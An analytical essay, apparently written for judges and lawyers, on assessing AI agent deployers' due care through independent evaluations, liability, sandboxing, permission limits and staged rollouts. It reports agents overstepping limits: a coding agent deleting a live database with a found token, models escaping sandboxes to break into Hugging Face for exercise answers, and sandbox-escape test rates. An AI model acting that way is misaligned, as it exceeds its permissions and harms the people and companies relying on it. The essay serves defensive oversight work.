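Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise and no equity in the company. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined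 categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in those categories.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose the extent of the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A judge who received such a report would have a credible source's conclusion without most of the reasons for it. The judge should ask to see the redacted evidence in private before giving the conclusion much weight.

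OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

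Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter agreement. For six weeks, Transluce staff will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. OpenAI approves the staff and covers the computing costs, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce will also say publicly which of its access requests OpenAI declined.

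METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

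These assessments cover developers' models and procedures, so they cannot replace the marketplace's own red-teaming. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model. METR has not seen the marketplace's payment tool, its refund policy or the employee who approves unusual refunds.

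A smaller deployer can hire security testers for a week or two, even though it will not get six METR employees in its office. It can also pay outsiders who report weaknesses, ask the company that sold it the agent for its red-teaming record, or share the cost of an assessment with other customers. Assessing a complete agent is still expensive, as EconoTimes notes, and Hand's formula applies to red-teaming too. If attacks could cost sellers $28,000 a month, a $30,000 assessment that might halve the loss would pay for itself in a little over two months. With the cap in place, it would take almost two years, and a cheaper exercise might be enough.

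The deployer can also easily copy the better terms from the developers' agreements. The testers should choose their own attacks, and their fee should not depend on the result. Their report should say who paid them and what access they requested but did not get. The deployer may keep attack details confidential but should not edit the conclusions, and the full report should go to someone with the power to stop the launch. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explains that the standard requires evaluators, among other things, to have a public policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find. A marketplace could write the standard into its contract with the testers.

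The testers are still not fully independent, because they want the marketplace to hire them again. Leading evaluators of AI models similarly depend on developers for access. Ramakrishnan adds that former employees of the big developers founded many of these organizations and may still own shares in those developers.

### Does liability discourage looking?

A thorough red-teaming record can hurt the deployer that made it, because it proves that the deployer knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan develops this argument for AI developers. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look too hard for risks in their products, since what they find may damage their reputation or attract scrutiny. The prospect of lawsuits gives them another reason. A company can offer its record as proof of reasonable care, but a claimant's lawyer can use the same record to show that the product causes this kind of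 harm and that the company knew it.

American courts may award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a defendant that consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk. So a company may prefer not to test, and if it finds something worrying, it may prefer not to weigh it carefully, disclose it or investigate further.

Lawyers know this pattern from suits over toxic substances. Ramakrishnan expects it to be worse for AI because regulators can penalize makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods or require them to test and report, while AI developers face no comparable regime. The pattern is also more worrying for AI because society relies on the developers themselves to discover what their models might do.

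Ramakrishnan thinks replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem. A company shown to have known of a risk would still face punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but ordinary compensation alone may be too small to make companies careful enough. Strict liability would also make evidence of causation more damaging, because the claimant would need to prove little else.

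Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it. If a criminal uses a published model, the victim will struggle to prove which model it was, because the developer has no logs. That gives the developer a reason to publish, even though publishing is riskier. Under negligence, the developer must also consider that a jury may find the choice careless, a consideration that strict liability removes. A marketplace that keeps few logs of its refund agent's work would benefit from the same difficulty in proving what happened.

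The argument is somewhat weaker against deployers. A negligence claim can succeed if the deployer should have known of a risk, and every deployer should know about prompt injection by now. Ignorance mainly protects the deployer from punitive damages, and it may not help much with a jury. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. A weakness that the marketplace found and fixed before the accident does it little harm in court, but documents describing weaknesses it left open are dangerous. A deployer therefore has the strongest reason not to look where it suspects a problem it cannot afford to fix, which is where sellers most need someone to look.

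One reply is to penalize developers that don't investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses a suit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed competent, independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable for having hired no such evaluators. A due-care defense has a milder version of this effect wherever the deployer carries the burden of persuasion, because a deployer with no record of investigating loses. In an ordinary negligence case, where the plaintiff carries it, the lack of a record can help the deployer. This is a good argument for shifting the burden, at least on the question of whether the deployer investigated.

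Another reply is to protect findings that a company makes in good faith. In 2005, Congress made the safety analyses that American hospitals prepare for specialized patient safety organizations generally confidential and privileged, but patients can still obtain their ordinary medical records. A similar law for agents could keep red-team reports out of court while leaving logs, permissions and payment records available. Texas already gives companies a defense for some violations that they discover through their own testing. Protecting red-team reports might deprive injured people of their best proof that the marketplace knew about a weakness and ignored it. Legislators could reduce that harm by protecting only findings about weaknesses that the deployer fixed or reported within, say, 30 days.

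Many companies will ask their lawyers to commission the red-teaming, hoping that legal privilege will keep the report secret. In the United States, privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for expected litigation. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a claimant can still ask an engineer, for example, whether the agent obeyed forged receipts. A court may also decide that the report itself is not protected. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons.

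Even when privilege applies, a deployer generally cannot rely on part of a report as proof of care and withhold the rest from the claimant. Lawyers may also limit who reads the report, so the engineers who could fix the problems may learn less about them. A deployer that expects to need a due-care defense should have its routine red-teaming done as ordinary safety work and assume that a court will read the results. It can keep privilege for legal advice about those results.

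Ramakrishnan doubts that adjusting liability can fully remove the incentive not to look for risks, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate them and empower independent parties to check that they do so before harm occurs. If everyone must test, a company no longer gains by avoiding the evidence. For deployers, this duty should depend on what the agent can do, so it makes sense for an agent that can empty a seller's balance but not for one that answers questions about opening hours. Companies would still be tempted to do the minimum, especially if inspectors only checked that a report existed, so inspectors would have to read the transcripts and occasionally try an attack themselves.

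## How to judge sandboxing and limits on what the agent may do

Red-teamers can report only on the attacks they tried. A limit on what the refund agent may do can also stop attacks that nobody thought of, as long as something other than the agent enforces it. If the payment system rejects every refund above $200, a larger one will not go through, whether the agent misread a receipt or obeyed a fraudster. A judge should give such limits a lot of weight, often more than test results, once the deployer has shown that they were in force when the accident happened.

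Sandboxing means running an agent in an environment that limits what it can access and change. A spending cap or a read-only database connection limits a single tool in the same way.

### Why a limit can be worth more than a test

IMDA points out that an agent's tools usually determine what it can do, and therefore how much harm follows if it malfunctions. Many agents combine a language model, whose choices vary, with ordinary software that follows fixed rules. A deployer can put its limits in the ordinary software, where testing works much better. The refund agent may receive any message a customer can write, but a program that checks payments against a $200 cap needs testing on only a few kinds of case. A tester can try amounts just above and below the cap, foreign currencies, and a large refund split into small ones, all in an afternoon.

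Limits also reduce the harm from tasks that the tests missed. If 1% of the refund agent's live tasks were unlike anything tested, the worst case would be about 2,060 harmful acts a month. At $2,000 each, they would cost about $4.1 million. The $200 cap would reduce that to about $412,000, even if the marketplace didn't know what the unfamiliar tasks were.

The cap does not prevent harmful payments below it, such as $150 sent to the wrong person, so the marketplace needs tests and monitoring to catch those. A written instruction never to refund more than $200 does not count as a limit, because a limit must make the payment fail if the agent attempts it.

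### PocketOS's deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the accident to April 24, 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it without being asked. In an unrelated file it found an access token, which works like a password for software, and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at its cloud provider, Railway.

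Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) reports that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup’s Saturday Morning Operations* (2026) reports that the token was meant for adding and removing web domains but also allowed destructive operations. Railway's system did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion. The agent broke its instructions but, as Brinsa observes, never exceeded its access.

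The backups on the same volume were deleted with the database, but Railway kept separate disaster backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said in a statement reported in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that Railway restored the data 30 minutes after he contacted PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Cooper also said that the agent had used an old interface that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions, and that Railway then fixed this.

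Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that advertises safety faster than it delivers it. His criticism of Railway was fair, because a request to confirm the deletion by text message or email might have prevented it. But a rental company that sued PocketOS could reply that PocketOS should have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a backup somewhere else. Both companies could have prevented the loss, and neither can use the other's mistake as an excuse.

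Replit's coding assistant had already deleted a live database, and by May 2026 IMDA was citing a coding agent's deletion of a company's database as an example of agents' unpredictability. A deployer whose coding agent deletes live data after April 2026 will therefore find it very hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Deployers of any agent, not only coding agents, should also now expect it to use a key it finds, whatever the key was for.

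### The limits to look for

The refund agent needs to read the customer's message, the receipt, the order and the refund policy. It does not need other customers' messages or the sellers' bank details, which it might leak. PocketOS's experience suggests that a deployer should also search everything the agent can read for stray passwords and tokens.

The agent should be able to change even less. It has to create refunds and add notes to a case, but it should not be able to edit its own permissions, its logs or the price of an order. The price is easy to overlook, but if the payment system caps each refund at the order's price, an agent that can change the price can raise its own limit.

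Spending limits should cover where the money goes as well as how much the agent pays. If refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order, a fraudster who fools the agent still cannot direct someone else's refund to a new account.

The agent also needs to contact very few people and systems. It may write to the customer in the case and ask the delivery company about a parcel, but it has no reason to browse the web. A short list of approved addresses is safer than a list of forbidden ones, since nobody can list every dangerous site.

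The agent should have its own credentials, each limited to the powers one job requires and set to expire. If it shares a key with employees or other software, the marketplace may be unable to tell who made a payment, or to cut off the agent without stopping everyone else's work. If a provider doesn't offer narrow keys, the deployer can keep the broad key in a separate program that accepts only certain requests from the agent.

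An agent that writes or tests software should work in an environment isolated from live systems. The isolation must cover credentials as well as networks, because a key to the live system can also give the agent access to it. The refund agent cannot be completely isolated, since its job is to move real money, but it can reach the payment system through a service that accepts only an order number and an amount.

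Some mistakes will get through, so the deployer should make actions reversible where it can. The marketplace could hold each refund for a day before the money leaves, or mark records as deleted and erase them a month later. The deployer should also keep backups where the agent's credentials do not work. Actions that cannot be reversed, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, need tighter limits or a person's approval.

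Finally, a cap on each payment does not limit the total: 200,000 refunds of $200 each could come to $40 million a month. Suppose the agent normally pays out $150,000 a day and the marketplace caps the daily total at $180,000. On an ordinary day, a fraudster with a trick that works every time could take about $30,000 before payments stopped. If every payment that day were harmful, the loss would be $180,000. A daily cap for each seller, set a little above that seller's normal refunds, would do more to protect the seller who might otherwise sue. Both caps have to cover the combined payments of all copies of the agent.

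### Proving that a limit was in force

A written policy that caps refunds at $200 is weak evidence that the cap was in force when the accident happened, because a manager may have raised it to $5,000 for the holiday sales and forgotten to lower it. The deployer needs a record of the settings on the day of the accident, ideally one that the system made automatically and nobody could edit later.

The deployer should also have regularly compared what the agent was permitted to do with what it needed to do. In a useful review, the deployer lists the permissions the agent has not used for, say, 90 days and explains why it still has them. Such a review can miss problems if it relies on labels, because a permission's label may not match what it allows. PocketOS's token might have passed a review of labels, since its purpose was harmless. Only someone who looked up what the token could do, or tried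 it on a copy of the system, would have found the problem.

Settings can also fail to work as intended, so the best evidence is a dated test in which someone tried to exceed the limit and could not.

| Limit | Record from the day of the accident | Test of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | The records and folders open to the agent's account | Request another customer's file through that account |
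| Changing | The operations the account could perform | Try to edit an order's price and the agent's own permissions |
| Contacting | The approved addresses, and a log of blocked connections | Try to open a public web page from the agent's environment |
| Credentials | Each key's purpose, powers and expiry date | On a copy of the system, use each key for something it should not allow |
| Isolation | The rules separating test systems from live ones | Try to reach the live database from the test system |
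| Reversibility and backups | The delay on payments and deletions, and who could erase the backups | Cancel a delayed payment; restore a backup and time it |
| Spending | The caps, the permitted destinations and every change to them | Request $201, then many small refunds, then a refund to a new account |

These tests are cheap compared with red-teaming, and a deployer can repeat them automatically every night. If the marketplace ran them only at launch and the accident happened six months later, a judge should ask what changed in between.

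### When sandboxes failed

A limit outside the model is only as reliable as the software and people that maintain it. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that their models had escaped supposedly sealed environments, reached the internet and broken into other organizations' computers. This happened while developers and their contractors were testing how well the models could hack, not while deployers were using them for ordinary business.

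In the most serious case, OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were working on hacking exercises in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, according to its technical report on the incident. The agents escaped the sandbox and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the exercises. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's report. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

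OpenAI had already had a warning on July 5, when its staff found that agents had taken control of a supporting service in the research environment. The staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the exercises on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet by exploiting a different flaw. A deployer that repairs a broken limit therefore needs to test the entire barrier again, including any shared services that have wider access than the agent.

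OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and recommended several independent controls for each purpose. If each of two barriers has a 1% chance of being open on a given day, both will be open on one day in 10,000, but only if they fail independently. A single typing error can disable two refund caps that read the same settings file. A cap in the marketplace's software and another at its bank are much better. OpenAI also warned that nobody can guarantee once and for all that the controls will hold, since several apparently unrelated changes may combine to open a gap.

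OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic had checked 141,006 test runs and found six affected. That search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious.

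A configuration error had connected those models to the real internet, so they had not broken through a barrier to reach it. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The same outside partner had built all four exercises.

Meta had the same problem. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company. According to Cyber Daily, Irregular told Reuters that this was the issue Anthropic had already disclosed and that it did not involve a "sandbox escape". UK AISI's accident with Mythos 5 was different because, Anthropic explains, the institute had deliberately connected that exercise to the internet, as it normally did at the time but no longer does.

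Trying to open a public web page from inside the sandbox might have exposed the configuration error before any model ran. A deployer that relies on a contractor's sandbox should run this test or ask the contractor for the result.

### What deployers could foresee afterwards

These incidents do not show that the refund agent is likely to hack anyone, because hacking was the models' task and they lacked the safeguards that customers normally get. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. The company has an interest in this result, but it makes sense that a model behaves differently when its instructions tell it to stay within bounds.

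The incidents are much stronger evidence of what a deployer could foresee. Lowenstein Sandler told companies deploying agents that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". In August, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to question its sandboxing and containment. After July 21, a deployer that relies on a single barrier to contain a model with strong hacking skills should be able to explain why it thought one was enough. After July 30, it should not assume that an environment is sealed because a contractor or a settings page describes it as sealed.

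A deployer whose agent escaped its sandbox in May 2026 has a better argument that it took due care if the escape used a flaw that nobody knew about. An ordinary configuration error doesn't support that argument, because such errors caused security failures long before AI agents existed.

The incidents also suggest that a deployer should test its limits with tasks that the agent cannot properly complete. PocketOS's agent went looking for a token because something had blocked its task. In OpenAI's exercises, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorized messages to one another. The marketplace could give the refund agent a valid claim for $900 and see whether it hands the case to an employee or makes five payments of $180. Agents in OpenAI's exercises were also more likely to explore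 the sandbox the longer they worked, so the marketplace could limit how long the agent may spend on one case. This would affect few cases when most refunds take a minute.

### What a weakened sandbox can show

No one can be sure that a sandbox has no gaps, so it helps to know what a model does when it finds one. Developers test this by leaving a gap on purpose. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's version of the test, in which the model gets a routine task in a weakened sandbox and something outside would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of these cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

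When someone cites sandbox test figures in court, it matters whether the agent reached outside the sandbox or used what was already inside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's November 2026 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

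This large improvement is relevant to a deployer's choice of model. Suppose the marketplace's sandbox had a gap for a whole month and one refund task in 1,000, or 200 tasks in all, tempted the agent to use it. The agent would misuse the gap 78 times at a rate of 39%, and about six times at 3.1%. But Anthropic designed its scenarios to be tempting, so the percentages don't measure how often temptation arises in refund work. The model may also have behaved better because it identified the scenarios as possible tests.

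Above all, a test in a weakened sandbox evaluates the model, not the deployer's own sandbox, so a marketplace that cites the 3.1% still has to show that its own limits worked. The figure is also far too high for a last line of defense, since six misuses a month could empty several sellers' balances. Capable models can also exploit weaknesses that testers did not create. In a September 2026 document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a real weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, though the company rated the incident as low severity.

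O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures at deployment reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. The measures they tried include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. A deployer can easily do both. But if a model reached outside in a third of cases, it would still do so in more than 1% of cases after a 96% reduction, so these measures can't replace closing the gap in the sandbox.

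### Do tight limits make agents useless?

Deployers may object that an agent is valuable because it can handle situations nobody planned for, and that every limit blocks some legitimate work. They are partly right. When OpenAI (2026) tightened its infrastructure after the Hugging Face incident, it acknowledged that the controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Under the refund cap, a customer owed $900 has to wait for an employee. In Hand's formula, the burden of a precaution includes the useful work it prevents.

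But many limits prevent no useful work. PocketOS's agent did not need to be able to delete a live database, and the refund agent can do its entire job without browsing the web. A deployer that claims a limit was impractical should be able to point to tasks in its logs that the limit would have blocked. If there are only a few, an employee can probably handle those tasks.

Limits can also make an agent more useful, because a deployer can safely give a restricted agent more independence. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it widened access to Mythos 5's security skills. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the risk is much lower if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a repair for a software flaw, than if they can direct the model themselves. Likewise, a marketplace that caps refunds and delays them by a day can let its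 agent pay most of them without asking anyone. It could hardly justify this if each mistake might cost thousands of dollars and be irreversible.

The objection that limits make an agent less useful is strongest for agents with open-ended jobs. A research assistant that can read only ten approved websites is of little use, and a coding agent has to change code. Deployers of such agents should rely more on separate credentials, isolated copies and tested backups, which leave the agent free to work but make its mistakes easier to undo. If a job requires broad powers over things that nobody can restore, the deployer should record which narrower arrangements it considered and why they would not have worked. It should also be ready to explain why it gave that job to an agent.

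## How to judge a staged rollout

A refund cap limits the cost of each mistake, but the marketplace still has to find out how often the agent makes mistakes with real customers. In a staged rollout, a deployer gives an agent more users, tasks or powers in steps, taking each step only if the results of the last one justify it. Early stages can produce better evidence than tests because the requests are real. They also do far less harm than a full launch would if the agent turns out to be worse than its tests suggested.

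### How much harm a stage risks

By the rule of three, N clean tasks leave open a failure rate of up to about 3/N at 95% confidence. If the next stage consists of m tasks, the expected number of harmful acts in it is therefore at most about

3m/N

After 10,000 clean tests, the marketplace risks up to 0.6 harmful acts in a first stage of 2,000 refunds, and up to 60 if it gives the agent all 200,000 without stages.

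A judge may also want to know how likely it is that anything will go wrong at all. The chance of one more success after N successes, (N + 1)/(N + 2), comes from a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes a uniform prior, which means that before the tests every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. When we multiply the chances for the next m tasks together, nearly everything cancels, leaving (N + 1)/(N + m + 1). The chance of at least one harmful act is therefore

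m/(N + m + 1)

| Next stage, after 10,000 clean tests | Expected harmful acts, at most | Chance of at least one | Expected loss at $2,000 each, at most | With the $200 cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 refunds | 0.6 | 17% | $1,200 | $120 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 50% | $6,000 | $600 |
| 50,000 | 15 | 83% | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| 200,000 | 60 | 95% | $120,000 | $12,000 |

Each clean stage increases N, so the next stage can be larger for the same risk. A stage equal in size to the number of clean tasks so far risks up to three harmful acts, with about an even chance of at least one. On that schedule, the marketplace would run stages of 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 refunds. If all were clean, its first full month would then risk at most about 4 harmful acts instead of 60.

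Like the rule of three, both formulas assume that the next stage resembles the tasks already counted, that failures are independent, that the agent hasn't changed and that no harm was missed. Laplace's result also depends on the uniform prior, so someone with good reason to trust the agent beforehand would get lower risk estimates.

The assumption that the stages resemble each other is often the weakest. If employees invented the 10,000 tests, a judge may prefer to count only live refunds. After a clean first stage of 2,000, N would then be 2,000 instead of 12,000, and a full month would risk up to 300 harmful acts instead of 50.

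### What a deployer can stage

The simplest approach is to start with a few users. The marketplace could send a random 1% of refund requests to the agent and the rest to its clerks. If it chose its most loyal customers instead, it would learn little about how the agent handles fraudsters. The robotaxi company Waymo initially limited its freeway rides to a select group of riders when it began offering them in November 2025, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). That limited the number of passengers at risk, but Waymo did not choose which other drivers shared the freeway with its cars.

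A deployer can also start with easy tasks. The agent might handle only parcels that the delivery company has confirmed as lost, while clerks deal with disputes about quality. A clean record on lost parcels is poor evidence of how the agent will handle disputes, so the count of clean tasks should start again for each new type of task.

Expanding the agent's powers in stages limits the harm from each mistake. The refund agent might begin in a "shadow" stage, in which it recommends a decision on each live request but a clerk decides independently and makes the payment. It could then pay up to $20 by itself, and later up to $200. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends tests on stored cases, then stress tests in a sandbox, then a shadow or "canary" stage. In a canary stage, a new version handles a small part of the live work, and the deployer can quickly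 go back to the old one.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about agents that modify themselves, suggests several ways to limit a canary stage, including by share of requests, available tools and data, running time and budget. According to the paper, a small share of requests may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarizes. The refund agent moves money, so its powers need tighter limits too. The paper also notes that restoring the old version cannot undo some acts. The marketplace cannot recover money that a fraudster has withdrawn, even though it can switch the agent off in a minute.

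Finally, a deployer can reduce human approval in steps. An employee might approve every refund at first, then a random tenth of them, then only unusual ones. The marketplace must count what the agent proposed during these stages, even if nobody lost money. If the employee stopped five bad refunds out of 2,000, the agent failed five times. At that rate, the agent would commit about 500 harmful acts a month without the employee.

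It is best to change an agent's workload, tools and approvals one at a time. If a marketplace doubles the agent's workload, connects a new payment tool and drops the approvals on the same day, it will struggle to work out which change caused a problem.

### What makes a stage a real gate

A deployer might schedule an agent to handle 1% of requests in March, 10% in April and 100% in May. If nothing that happens in March can change the plan for April, this is just a slow launch. The deployer should be able to show that a bad result would have stopped the rollout.

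Judging a staged rollout requires that the deployer fix the size and duration of each stage beforehand. An agent handling 1% of requests takes a month to issue 2,000 refunds, but at full volume it takes about seven hours, which is too short for most sellers to notice that money is missing. A deployer that fixes neither figure can end a stage early while the record is still clean, or prolong it after a bad start until the average looks better.

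The criteria for advancing and stopping should also be in writing before the stage begins. Huo and colleagues recommend measurable criteria for correctness, safety and compliance, based on the steps an agent took or on results over many runs. Calculating how many failures to expect can help set these criteria. The highest failure rate that the refund agent's tests do not rule out is one in 3,333 tasks. At that rate, a stage of 2,000 tasks would have three or more harmful acts only about 2% of the time, so that many would be a strong sign that the tests were misleading.

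The marketplace's plan might read: "Stage 1 will last at least 30 days and cover 2,000 refunds. We will then wait 30 days for complaints. If we find no harmful acts, we will move to the next stage. If we find one or two, we will fix the cause and repeat the stage. If we find three, or if the agent pays anyone except the customer who bought the goods, we will stop the agent at once and return it to testing."

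The plan should name a person who can stop the agent without asking anyone else, preferably someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch. It should also require a record of each decision, with the date, the results available at the time and the reasons. The most useful entries record decisions to delay a stage or to go ahead despite a warning. Huo and colleagues advise keeping the agent's logs for at least the length of the rollout plan. A deployer that may need a due-care defense should keep them until it is too late for anyone to sue.

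An agent that gets a new model or tool should return to an earlier stage of the rollout. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends replaying past incidents, red-team attacks and invented hard cases after every change to the model, the tools or the rules for the agent's memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents. A small change, such as a corrected spelling in the refund policy, might need only a few hundred replayed requests, but an agent with a new model should restart at the first live stage. The plan should specify in advance how much retesting each kind of change requires, since people who want to release an update quickly will tend to think it is minor.

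How cautious the schedule has to be depends partly on the cost of delay. If the agent saves the marketplace 50 cents on each refund, keeping it at 1% of requests for a month would forgo $99,000 in savings and spare sellers up to about $119,000 in expected losses. The delay might therefore be worthwhile. With the refund cap, the delay would spare sellers less than $12,000, and faster growth would be the better choice under Hand's formula.

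### Clinical trials

Drug regulators have used staged trials for decades. In the United States, phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 100 people and mainly test safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 usually involves 300 to 3,000. Only about a third of the drugs that enter phase 2 go on to phase 3, so these gates do stop drugs. If a deployer's agents have passed every gate they reached, a judge might reasonably ask what result would have stopped one.

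Even a very small stage can go badly wrong if its steps come too close together. In London in 2006, doctors gave the experimental antibody TGN1412 to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure, and longer gaps would probably have spared most of them. A deployer likewise needs to leave enough time between steps for any harm to show.

### Driverless cars in California

California's permits for driverless cars are a closer parallel, because their software also meets situations that nobody listed in advance. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry paying passengers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for each testing stage as 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.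 The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must then be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out.

The mileage alone proves little about serious accidents. The RAND study's figure of 275 million miles without a death is 5,500 times the 50,000 miles that California requires at each stage. The rest of the regime therefore matters more, including the safety case, the crash reports and the DMV's power to move a company back a step. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the department to reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a test driver to return to the car.

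The same rules require a manufacturer to get new approval for seven changes, including driving on a new type of road, driving in a new area and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For an ordinary car, the manufacturer must then drive at least 25,000 more test miles and update its safety case. A software update is not on the list. A deployer of AI agents that copied the list would miss the change most likely to matter, a new model, which can alter how an agent handles every task.

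California's best-known failure of staging happened under earlier rules. In May 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise wanted to carry passengers throughout San Francisco at all hours. City agencies asked the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to limit the service's hours, area and fleet size, and lift the limits gradually as the data improved. SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023) objected that the fleet would start at 100 cars and then grow at Cruise's sole discretion. It added that the cars generally shared the same software, so an error by one car could count as 200 errors if 200 cars would have made it. By the same reasoning, one harmful act by the refund agent in a stage that handles 1% of requests may mean about 100 a month at full volume.

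On August 10, the CPUC approved the expansion, although San Francisco protested that it set no limit on fleet size. Axios' *Robotaxis face challenges amid expansion in San Francisco* (2023) reports that eight days later, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after two crashes, one of them with a fire truck.

On October 2, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over the pedestrian and stopped, then traveled about 20 feet with the pedestrian still underneath as it tried to pull over. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video Cruise showed officials the next day ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not disclose the later movement. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that Cruise could still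 test with a safety driver.

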